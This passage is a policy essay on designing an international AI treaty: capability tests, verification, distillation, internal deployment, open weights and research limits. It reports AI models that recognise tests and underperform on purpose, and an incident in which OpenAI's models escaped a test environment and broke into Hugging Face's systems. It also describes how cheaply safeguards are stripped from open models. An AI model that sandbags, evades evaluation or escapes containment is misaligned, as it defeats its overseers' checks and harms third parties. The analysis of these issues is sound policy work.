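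The trial is much closer to the real danger than a written test, but it does not prove that the models gave no help. In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, where a tenth of the unaided novices succeed, a doubling of that rate by AI would go undetected more often than not. Laboratory trials are also slow. Developers had already replaced the tested models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so an authority could not wait for a new trial before every release.

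Righetti argues that a model that cannot pass a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that can pass may still be harmless. This seems to contradict how safety testers usually talk, but it is right for a test that is easier than the real task, such as a biology quiz. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide someone through the laboratory work.

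A model's success on a realistic test is stronger evidence than its failure. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, it showed that it had the ability, and no later failure could change that. AISI learned less from GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, which showed only that the model had not succeeded with those tools and that budget. Someone else might have got better results from it. An institute would therefore do best to use easy tests to clear models and realistic ones to show that they are dangerous.

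As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one in five models like Heron is dangerous, and a test detects 70% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the test flags Heron, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 78%. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to about 7%, which may be far too high for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

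Newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR raised the concern that this could weaken assessments of a model's behaviour in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use or not show everything it can do. In the example above, if this cut the detection rate from 70% to 35%, a clean result would leave about a 15% chance of danger.

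A fixed pass mark is hard to interpret if a model can underperform on purpose. If Heron's successor gets the same score as Heron, it may be equally capable, or it may be more capable and underperforming. Making the pass mark stricter by a set amount does not solve this, because nobody knows how far the model's score understates its ability. A high score on a dangerous task is still good evidence of capability, since a model cannot fake a successful break-in.

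### Making imperfect tests usable

Defenders of evaluations can reply that other safety decisions also rely on imperfect tests. A regulator can set the capability limit well below the level it considers dangerous, test repeatedly and ask the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

A margin allows for both poor elicitation and later improvements. Under a treaty meant to stop models that can break into well-protected networks, states could impose conditions on any model that completes The Last Ones. They would have imposed them on Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. This lag suggests how long the conditions would keep an ability from people who can download models freely. But a wide margin also restricts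 many models that would have been harmless.

Repeated testing works well when the tests fail for unrelated reasons. In the example with invented numbers, three independent clean results would reduce the chance that Heron is dangerous from 20% to below 1%. But if Heron recognises all three tests, or if every team lacks the same tool, the second and third results add almost no information. Institutes in different countries, with their own methods and staff, would be less likely to miss the same danger, so Boreal has good reason to repeat some of Arden's tests.

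A safety case brings the evidence together and shows where it is weak. The developer might argue that Heron cannot make biological weapons at all, and that its skill at break-ins is tolerable because only vetted firms can use it. Reviewers can then challenge each step. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in this way in May, and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its size and the framing of its questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

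Safety cases help most where the developer carries the burden of proof. That review did not show that Anthropic's models were dangerous, so it would have had no legal effect under Anthropic's draft bill. Under a rule requiring developers to prove safety, it would have been enough to delay permission until Anthropic improved its argument.

A safety case also includes promises about what happens after release, which somebody has to check. Scher and Thiergart warn that checking them could require monitoring every running copy of a model, and suggest keeping the parameters inside a few closely watched data centres. They avoided using safety cases as their main example of a treaty rule because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a good safety case would contain.

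Capability tests seem good enough to justify refusing permission or attaching conditions to it when the risk is cyberattack, since a test can closely resemble the real task and give a result within days. They are weaker for biological weapons, because a realistic test takes months and nobody can ethically complete it. They are weaker still for loss of control, because the model may undermine the test.

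### Testing a rival's secret models

METR's work at Anthropic shows how difficult this could become between rival states. Anthropic volunteered for the assessment and gave METR access that METR called unprecedented. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of what might slow further progress.

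METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgement. A treaty could give its testers the same right, but Boreal would have to trust testers who had seen evidence that it could not see itself.

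Such testing is easier between friendly countries. AISI, a British government body, tested an American company's model before release with the model's safeguards off. Arden is unlikely to give Boreal's institute the same access to Heron. The models in the Zero Energy tests came up with their own ideas for breaking in, tested them, and built or repaired the tools they needed, so Boreal's testers could come home with working methods of attack. Arden could also learn from Boreal's tests which systems Boreal most wants to protect.

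Arden's own institute could instead run the tests while observers from Boreal watch the procedure and see only the result. Institutes from countries that both sides trust could also run them. Scher and Thiergart mention another option, in which an AI system that both states trust examines the model and reports only its verdict. This could protect secrets better than human testers would, but it depends on progress in AI that may not come, and both states would first have to agree that the examining system was reliable.

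Sharing only the verdict protects Arden's secrets, but Boreal learns little about the quality of the test. Boreal would want to know how long the testers worked, which tools they gave Heron and whether they trained it further. Arden could disclose most of this without revealing how Heron works, so a treaty should probably require a minimum testing effort and a record of it.

None of these arrangements would cover a military model that Arden never declared. If Arden's intelligence service has secretly copied Heron and trained the copy further for attacks, Boreal can learn only the copy's minimum capabilities from the published test results.

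## Use restrictions that each state enforces at home

Most misuse of Heron would take far too little computing for Boreal's inspectors to notice. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose Heron has 100 billion parameters and someone lets it use 100 million tokens to break into a network, as much as AISI allowed in one of its tests. The attempt would take:

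2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A single H100 running at 40% of full speed could do that in about 14 hours. Training Heron took a million times as much.

The attack would also look like legitimate work. A security firm testing a client's network and a criminal attacking a hospital would send Heron much the same requests, and the only difference might be that the client had agreed. To find out whether the target agreed, someone has to read private messages, question people and perhaps search a house. Police can do this with a warrant, but few governments would give foreign inspectors the same powers. A treaty therefore has to rely on each state's own police and courts.

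Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal, with or without AI, though they accept that some harmful uses may need new laws. A treaty could therefore leave most uses to existing law and list only the few that worry other states.

### What a treaty could require

Each state's most basic duty is to make the listed uses a crime. Common wording matters because states usually extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries. If Arden's law did not cover AI-assisted attacks on foreign computers, a hacker in Arden could attack Boreal's hospitals without facing prosecution at home or extradition to Boreal.

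A treaty could also require states to license firms that use AI for dangerous work, as Arden did when it let only vetted security firms probe networks with Heron. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules on use can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because the cost of compliance discourages businesses from adopting AI at all. That is a good reason to require licences for only a few hazardous activities.

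States could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes. The freight company DHL already checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and EU sanctions lists, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Cloud companies could check names in the same way, but a customer who is on no list may still plan an attack or rent the chips for someone else. The checks would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

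Finally, companies could be required to report serious incidents, and states to help one another investigate them. An international body can assist even if it has no power to arrest people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, already has a mandate to help members investigate and prosecute private offenders, according to its description of its work on terrorism (OPCW, 2026).

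### The duty to pass criminal laws on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention also regulates things that most people use harmlessly. Members may make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but each must ensure that nobody on its territory uses them for anything else. For example, police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each state must prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids to states. This includes "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". Each state must also apply those laws to its citizens abroad, give other members legal assistance, and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. OPCW guidance allows criminal or administrative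 penalties, so states with different legal systems can comply in different ways.

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows how many members have passed laws to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The basic measures in its table include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and controls on trade in listed chemicals.

| Reported national law | States in 2013 | States in July 2025 |
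|---|---|---|
| Some law implementing the convention | 142 | 166 |
| All the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Penalties that fully cover citizens abroad | 122 | 132 |
| No law reported | 47 | 27 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. In 2025, 63 of them, about a third, still lacked a complete set of basic laws. Only 23 more states completed the set between 2013 and 2025, and at that rate the rest would need another 33 years. Of the 27 states without a law, 25 had at least told the OPCW of a draft.

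The states reported these figures themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, but only nine of the 27 without a law did. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, and the OPCW suspects poor record-keeping is part of the reason. Several could not fully describe their own laws, often because ministries had not told the national authority about changes.

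In June 2020 new chemicals joined the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled list. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in the domestic law of only 82 members. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. These are the most worrying figures for an AI treaty, which would probably have to revise its list of prohibited uses much more often.

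Some national laws already refer directly to the convention's list instead of copying it, which can allow changes to take effect without a new vote. An AI treaty could require this, though some parliaments would object to an international body changing their criminal law.

An AI treaty might have a better record if it began with a few states with large AI industries, because their governments would be better staffed. But a criminal can rent computing power from almost anywhere, so a country with no AI industry and no relevant law could still be a convenient base.

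### Binding every state at once

In April 2004, the UN Security Council feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private involvement with these weapons, including attempts, assistance and financing. States must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

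The resolution gave states six months to file a first report. Twenty years later, 185 had done so and eight had not, according to the UN. But a state can file a report without enforcing the law. At a Security Council briefing in March 2026, several members said that many states, particularly developing countries, still lacked capacity and had trouble getting technical help. Costa Rica was still working on its national plan for carrying out the resolution in April 2026, 22 years after the vote, according to UNODA. Officials from nearly 20 ministries and institutions met that month for a workshop to develop it.

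The resolution's duty to pass laws covers only a "non-State actor", which it defines as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority. The duty covers a scientist who makes nerve gas for a terrorist group, but may not cover one who makes it on government orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention closes this gap by prohibiting state programmes, but no such treaty exists for AI. If the Security Council copied the resolution for AI, Arden would have to prosecute private hackers for acts that it could still let its intelligence service carry out.

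The Council could act quickly only if none of its five permanent members used a veto. These members include the United States and China, so a resolution aimed at private misuse seems much more likely than one that limits what governments do.

### European rules on AI use

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other private firms, a state must address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other measures. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, includes the EU's declaration on private firms. It also records that Ukraine, when it signed in May 2025, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". That promise is so broad that another state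 would find it hard to prove a breach.

Under Article 3, a state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

There is little evidence yet of how well states will comply. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 and counted 21 signatories a month later. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

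Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans particular practices, regardless of how much compute was used to train the system. These include harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

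The Act applies directly in every member state, so it avoids the long wait for national laws that has held back Article VII. National authorities still have to enforce the bans, while the Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Enforcement of the rules for those makers began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU therefore divides the work much as a layered treaty would, with a central body for models and national ones for most uses.

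But the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private contractor runs them. A system that only an intelligence service uses is therefore exempt. If police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

### What outsiders can check

Boreal can learn a fair amount about how Arden enforces its rules, but much less about whether people obey them.

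| Evidence | What Boreal can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published laws | Whether Arden has banned the agreed uses | Whether police enforce the bans |
| Budgets and staff | Whether Arden has the means to enforce them | Whether staff may investigate officials |
| Prosecutions | Whether Arden pursues some offenders | Offenders it missed or ignored |
| Incident reports | Which harms companies notice | Misuse that nobody noticed or reported |
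| Work in known data centres | Large-scale deployment, once inspectors have the equipment | One person's misuse, and work at hidden sites |

Laws are the easiest to check, and 159 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have sent the OPCW the text of at least some of theirs. But a law may have little effect in practice. According to UNODA, officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge export controls, and that practice mattered equally.

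Enforcement figures can be ambiguous. If Arden reports no prosecutions, its people may be obeying the law, or its police may not be looking for violations. A rise in reported incidents could mean that misuse is spreading or that companies are reporting it more honestly. Yearly reports would help if they used the same categories each time. The UK government publishes one on chemical weapons, the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. For AI, states could report how many licences they refused, how many firms they inspected and what happened after each serious incident.

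Large-scale deployment may become easier to observe if states build the data-centre checks that Harack and colleagues consider feasible, but inspectors would still usually miss individual cases of misuse. In one day, Heron's 8,000 chips could make about 14,000 break-in attempts of the size described earlier. If inspectors took 3,200 random samples of a day's work that included a single attempt, they would have about a one in five chance of sampling any part of it, and they would then have to recognise it as a crime. If Arden used a tenth of the chips for attacks, hundreds of the samples would come from those attacks, and inspectors would be much more likely to notice.

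### When the state is the user

Domestic enforcement is weakest when the offender is the government. If Arden's intelligence service uses its secret copy of Heron against Boreal's ministries, Arden's police are unlikely to investigate, and secrecy laws may prevent them from learning about it.

States can at least remove officials' legal excuses for breaking the rules. Canada's act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the Crown, so it applies to the government as well as to private citizens. Kiribati's law has a similar section. Under Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act*, neither an official position nor a superior's orders is a defence. Such rules may make officials hesitate, especially if they expect to lose power one day. But in many countries, the prosecutors who would bring such a case answer to the government they would be accusing.

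Syria shows what can happen when a state breaks the rules itself. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors then found its declaration inaccurate and incomplete, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. In April 2021, after investigators found that Syrian forces had repeatedly used poison gas, the other members suspended Syria's rights to vote, sit on the OPCW's Executive Council and hold office. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, after the Assad government fell.

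Proving a similar violation with AI would probably be harder. A gas attack leaves victims and often chemical traces in a known place, whereas a break-in may leave no sign of which model helped, or whether any did. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify, and Harack and colleagues rate their verification as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. The agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in November 2026, to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, falls mostly into this category because neither government can watch the other's commanders decide.

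Governments will therefore insist on some protection for military and intelligence work. The Council of Europe's convention exempts such work from its rules. A treaty could instead exempt some of it from inspection but still apply the ban to all of it, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention has no national security exception to its ban on chemical weapons. If a defector later revealed that Arden had used Heron against Boreal's hospitals, Arden would have violated the second kind of treaty, but under the first it could claim that it had broken no promise.

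### Are unverified rules worth having?

The case against these restrictions is that a treaty without effective implementation is "just a declaration of intent", as CBW Events puts it in its coverage of talks on the Biological Weapons Convention. Unverified rules may even be harmful if honest governments give up useful capabilities while dishonest ones keep theirs, or if Boreal spends less on its defences because it trusts a signed promise.

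This objection is strong against rules on government conduct but weaker against rules on private misuse. Arden has its own reasons to catch people who attack its hospitals and would do so even without foreign monitoring. Resolution 1540 and Article VII rely partly on that shared interest, since few governments want private groups to have nerve gas.

The states' interests diverge when the attackers live in Arden but all the victims are in Boreal. Arden's police may then have little reason to act, and may even welcome the attacks. A treaty duty to cooperate helps here because Boreal can check whether Arden complies. Boreal knows that the attack happened, can send Arden the evidence and ask for an arrest, and can see whether Arden responds. Boreal still can't tell how well Arden enforces its laws in general, but a series of ignored requests would be good evidence of bad faith.

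The treaty also gives Boreal a recognised way to complain. Without an agreed rule, it could say only that it disliked what Arden had done. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a member has ten days to answer another member's request to clear up a doubt about compliance. Governments can also raise suspicions without claiming more than they know. The U.S. State Department (2025) uses "compliance concerns" for cases where it has reason to suspect a violation but the facts or the law remain uncertain, and it tries to resolve them through diplomacy.

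Complaints work best against misuse that happens repeatedly and does limited damage each time, such as fraud or ordinary break-ins, because states can respond to one case before the next. They are of little use if a single misuse could start an epidemic. To prevent that kind of harm, states would have to keep the dangerous ability away from most users, which depends on the compute and evaluation layers.

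## What falls between the layers and the rules proposed to catch it

The compute and evaluation layers can keep a dangerous ability away from most people only if dangerous models pass through them. A model can avoid them by needing less compute than the threshold, by changing after its test, by staying inside the company that made it, or by coming from a country that never signed. Chinese open-weight models show several of these gaps at once. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were increasingly adopting these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the joint report, paid particular attention to Z.ai, a Chinese developer also called Zhipu.

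### Dangerous models below the threshold

Suppose a company in Arden trains a model called Wren that is as good as Heron at breaking into networks. The training uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the treaty's scrutiny threshold of 10²⁵, so Arden's institute never tests Wren.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, may be close to that line. It has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The usual estimate of training compute counts only the parameters in use, so by that estimate Z.ai could have pretrained it on 40 trillion tokens without reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

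A treaty could let officials designate a model as dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of compute, as the European Commission already can, but someone has to notice the model first. That is fairly easy with open-weight models, because any institute can download them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, came out 22 days after the model's release. A closed model like Wren might go unnoticed until someone used it in an attack.

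Designation therefore works best alongside a rule that a serious incident triggers a review. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), California already gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A treaty could also require the company to submit the model for testing once it reports an incident. This is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, but it would come too late if the first incident were an epidemic.

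The drawback of designation is that a company can't know before training whether officials will later designate its model. Arden might also suspect Boreal of asking to designate whichever Arden models sell best. Tying designation to a published score on an agreed test would limit officials' discretion, though it would give developers a reason to keep their scores just below the threshold.

### Small models that learn from large ones

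In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. This takes little compute. Suppose a firm has Heron, with its 100 billion parameters, write a trillion tokens of worked hacking exercises, and then trains a student with 10 billion parameters on them:

Writing the exercises: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training the student: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

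The total is less than 3% of the threshold, even if the treaty counts the computation that produced the training data. The student would know much less than Heron in general but might be nearly as good at hacking. Arden's conditions on Heron would not apply to the student, because the permission covered only Heron.

A rule of inherited status would apply the teacher's obligations to the student. Drafters could write the rule so that the teacher's training compute is added to the student's. The student would then count as a model of more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer would have to submit it for testing.

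It is hard to prove which model was the teacher. Comparing hashes is useless, because the student's parameters are entirely different. The best evidence is usually in the records of the company that runs the teacher, which may show a customer requesting enormous numbers of answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models in this way. The evidence in a particular case can be much weaker. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treated this as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' questions. In a treaty dispute, the accuser would often be a competitor relying on its own records.

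The rule could also cover far too many models. AI now writes a good deal of the text on the internet, so most new models learn something from older ones. Drafters would have to negotiate a minimum amount of teacher output below which the rule doesn't apply.

Modified copies of open-weight models raise the same problem on a larger scale. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. If every modified copy inherited a duty to undergo testing, a delivery company might need official permission to change how its chatbot handles refunds. It would be more sensible for copies to inherit the original's conditions of use and be tested only when someone trains them on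 a dangerous skill. Officials would still need to know where each copy came from. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) notes that the House report recommends an "AI bill of materials", in effect an ingredients list for software.

### Models that change after their tests

On 8 July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of an American model from February. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had made by training GLM-5.2 further without changing its design. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to attack well-protected software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them.

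The evaluation layer misses this kind of change because it tests a model only once. The natural remedy is to test again after any material change, but someone has to decide which changes are material. Kwon and Casper point out that developers decide this under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. California and New York require periodic updates but do not define which changes call for an earlier update.

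A treaty could instead set a numerical trigger, such as further training that uses more than 1% of the original compute. For Heron, the trigger would be 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which inspectors could measure. But a small amount of well-chosen training can matter a great deal. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model. At 2024 prices, $7,000 buys about 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of Heron's trigger.

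Better tools and longer running times can make a model more capable without changing its parameters, so inspectors who compared hashes of the parameters would miss the gains. To detect them, institutes would have to repeat their tests on a schedule, using the best tools available at the time.

Fully testing every update to a model would take a lot of testers. The British test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. If a company updated one model every week and each version needed a similar test, the testers would spend 208 days a year on that model alone. A more practical rule would require a quick automated test for each update and a full test every few months, or sooner if the quick test showed a jump in capability.

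### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as the use of a model only within the company that developed it. If a treaty requires permission only before release, the compute layer will record the model's training but the evaluation layer will not cover internal use. Internal use can also be riskier than public use. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often give their own researchers versions that comply with any request, and internal systems may be able to change the company's code or start new training runs.

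Existing and proposed laws cover internal use unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, could be enforced only against models released outside the company. California and New York cover internal use, but they leave key words such as "extensively" undefined and ask for summaries of risk but not the underlying test data. The EU's AI Act appears to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for scientific research.

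The proposed remedy is to evaluate a model before its developer uses it, but it is hard to say when use begins. Staff may try an early copy while training continues, and an internal system can change daily with no release date to mark a new version.

Testing can itself cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A duty to test before use would not have prevented that, so the treaty would also have to specify how securely developers must isolate a model during tests.

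Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. For a system that changes daily, resident inspectors are better suited than a single test. But Arden would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from Boreal. Another option is to require permission only for letting a model change code or start training runs without a person's approval. This would target the most worrying use, which is also the one companies value most. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, who said AI was already writing about 90% of the company's code.

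### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, none of the three layers offers much control. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would fit in the memory of about ten H100s, and even the MIRI agreement leaves groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Nobody can recall the copies either. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem even if its developer never released it.

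Conditions on release therefore have to be applied before a model is released. The most important tests are those run with the safeguards off, because attackers can remove them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with the low price that the House report gives for removing the safeguards altogether.

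Z.ai set itself a condition of this kind. It planned to withhold the model's parameters for two weeks and let only selected security firms use the model during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It admitted it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos Preview. Five months passed before GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to everyone, and Fasano and colleagues say defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

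A treaty could require this head start by barring the release of any model with a given cyber ability until defenders have had a comparable one for an agreed period. The natural delay is getting shorter. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. A delay would help much less with biological weapons, because defenders can't fix weaknesses in the human body as they can in software.

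There is still little evidence of harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, pointed out in October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and he thought this weakened the case for a ban. It does slightly, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Open models also help defenders. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

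Publishing a model's parameters warrants stricter rules than offering the same model through a company's own servers, because a mistaken release cannot be undone, while a mistaken delay sets publication back a few months. For cyber abilities, however, this reasoning supports a delay better than a permanent ban.

### Models from states outside the treaty

If a state never joins the treaty, its developers owe the members no declarations or tests. The treaty can still limit what members sell to that state and what they accept from it.

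Withholding chips is the natural choice, although it may only slow a determined developer. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might contain a few holdout countries, but that enough untracked chips in those countries would defeat the whole arrangement.

Limits on what treaty members accept from non-members are hard to enforce for open-weight models because the models are free. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States, so officials have no payment or shipment to stop at the border. The committees therefore recommend rules for American users, which Smalley reports would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Treaty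 members could similarly forbid their own companies to use untested models from non-members in sensitive work.

Such a rule would cost businesses money. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say that pressure on companies over Chinese models will raise costs for American firms and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. The rule also would not stop criminals from downloading the same model.

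Members can at least test a non-member's open model without the non-member's consent, share the results and warn the people who would have to defend against it. An agreement on release conditions may also be possible. The House report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If China wants to keep its best models at home for commercial reasons and the United States wants fewer dangerous models in circulation, the two could agree on release conditions despite their different motives.

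### Restricting research

The rules above cover models that already exist or that someone is about to build. Research restrictions would slow the discovery of methods for building dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of these restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms states could use to check such restrictions. To find secret projects, states could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services, as they would to find hidden data centres, and search buildings under international warrants. They could require known laboratories to register their research plans, submit papers before publication and let AI software read all their code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also examine large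 training runs for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. Anyone who discovered a method in secret would then have trouble using it at scale, because big clusters are the easiest to monitor.

Discovering new methods may take very little compute. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is well within the size of chip cluster that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret project would struggle to tell which of its discoveries would work at a larger scale.

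Scher guesses informally that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of algorithmic progress would take at least ten years, and a compute threshold would stay useful for much longer. AI systems that can do research could undo much of this benefit, because a secret project would no longer have to recruit scientists who might talk.

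Deciding which research to ban may be the hardest part, and Scher takes no position on it. A more efficient training method lowers the electricity bill for a hospital's diagnostic model, but it also lowers the compute needed for a dangerous one. Scher also acknowledges that the results of research are inherently difficult to predict. A short list of banned topics would miss the next discovery, and expanding the list to prevent this would cover much of computer science.

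Scientists would have good reason to object. Some would need approval for their plans and papers, and might have to work in secure rooms, without personal devices, on computers that record what they do. Scher warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Defenders can answer that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and that American law already makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default. But far more civilians use AI methods than need to know how to build a warhead.

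A treaty that aims at a halt probably needs research restrictions, but they are much harder to justify in one that only requires tests above a threshold. Leading companies could instead agree to guard the efficient methods they already keep secret, which would slow the spread of those methods without restricting what anyone studies.

### The price of closing the gaps

The compute rule appeals to drafters because a developer can tell in advance whether it applies and another state has some way to check. Few of the extra rules are both as predictable for developers and as checkable by other states.

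| Rule | When a developer can tell that it applies | What another state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training | Chips, power use and records |
| Designation by capability | After a test or an official decision | Test results, if institutes share them |
| Inherited status | When choosing a model or data to build on | Little, without the teacher's records |
| New test after a change | Before further training, if the trigger is compute | Changed parameters, but not better tools |
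| Test before internal use | Before staff get access | Little, without inspectors on site |
| Release conditions | Before release | Whether the parameters are public |
| Review after an incident | After the harm | Incidents with victims abroad |
| Limits on non-members | Before adopting a model | Public contracts, but few private uses |
| Research restrictions | Before the work, if the list is clear | Little of what needs only a few chips |

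Release conditions come closest to the compute rule in ease of verification, because publication is a single, visible act. They also address the one mistake that nobody can reverse, so they have the strongest case for inclusion in the first version of a treaty.

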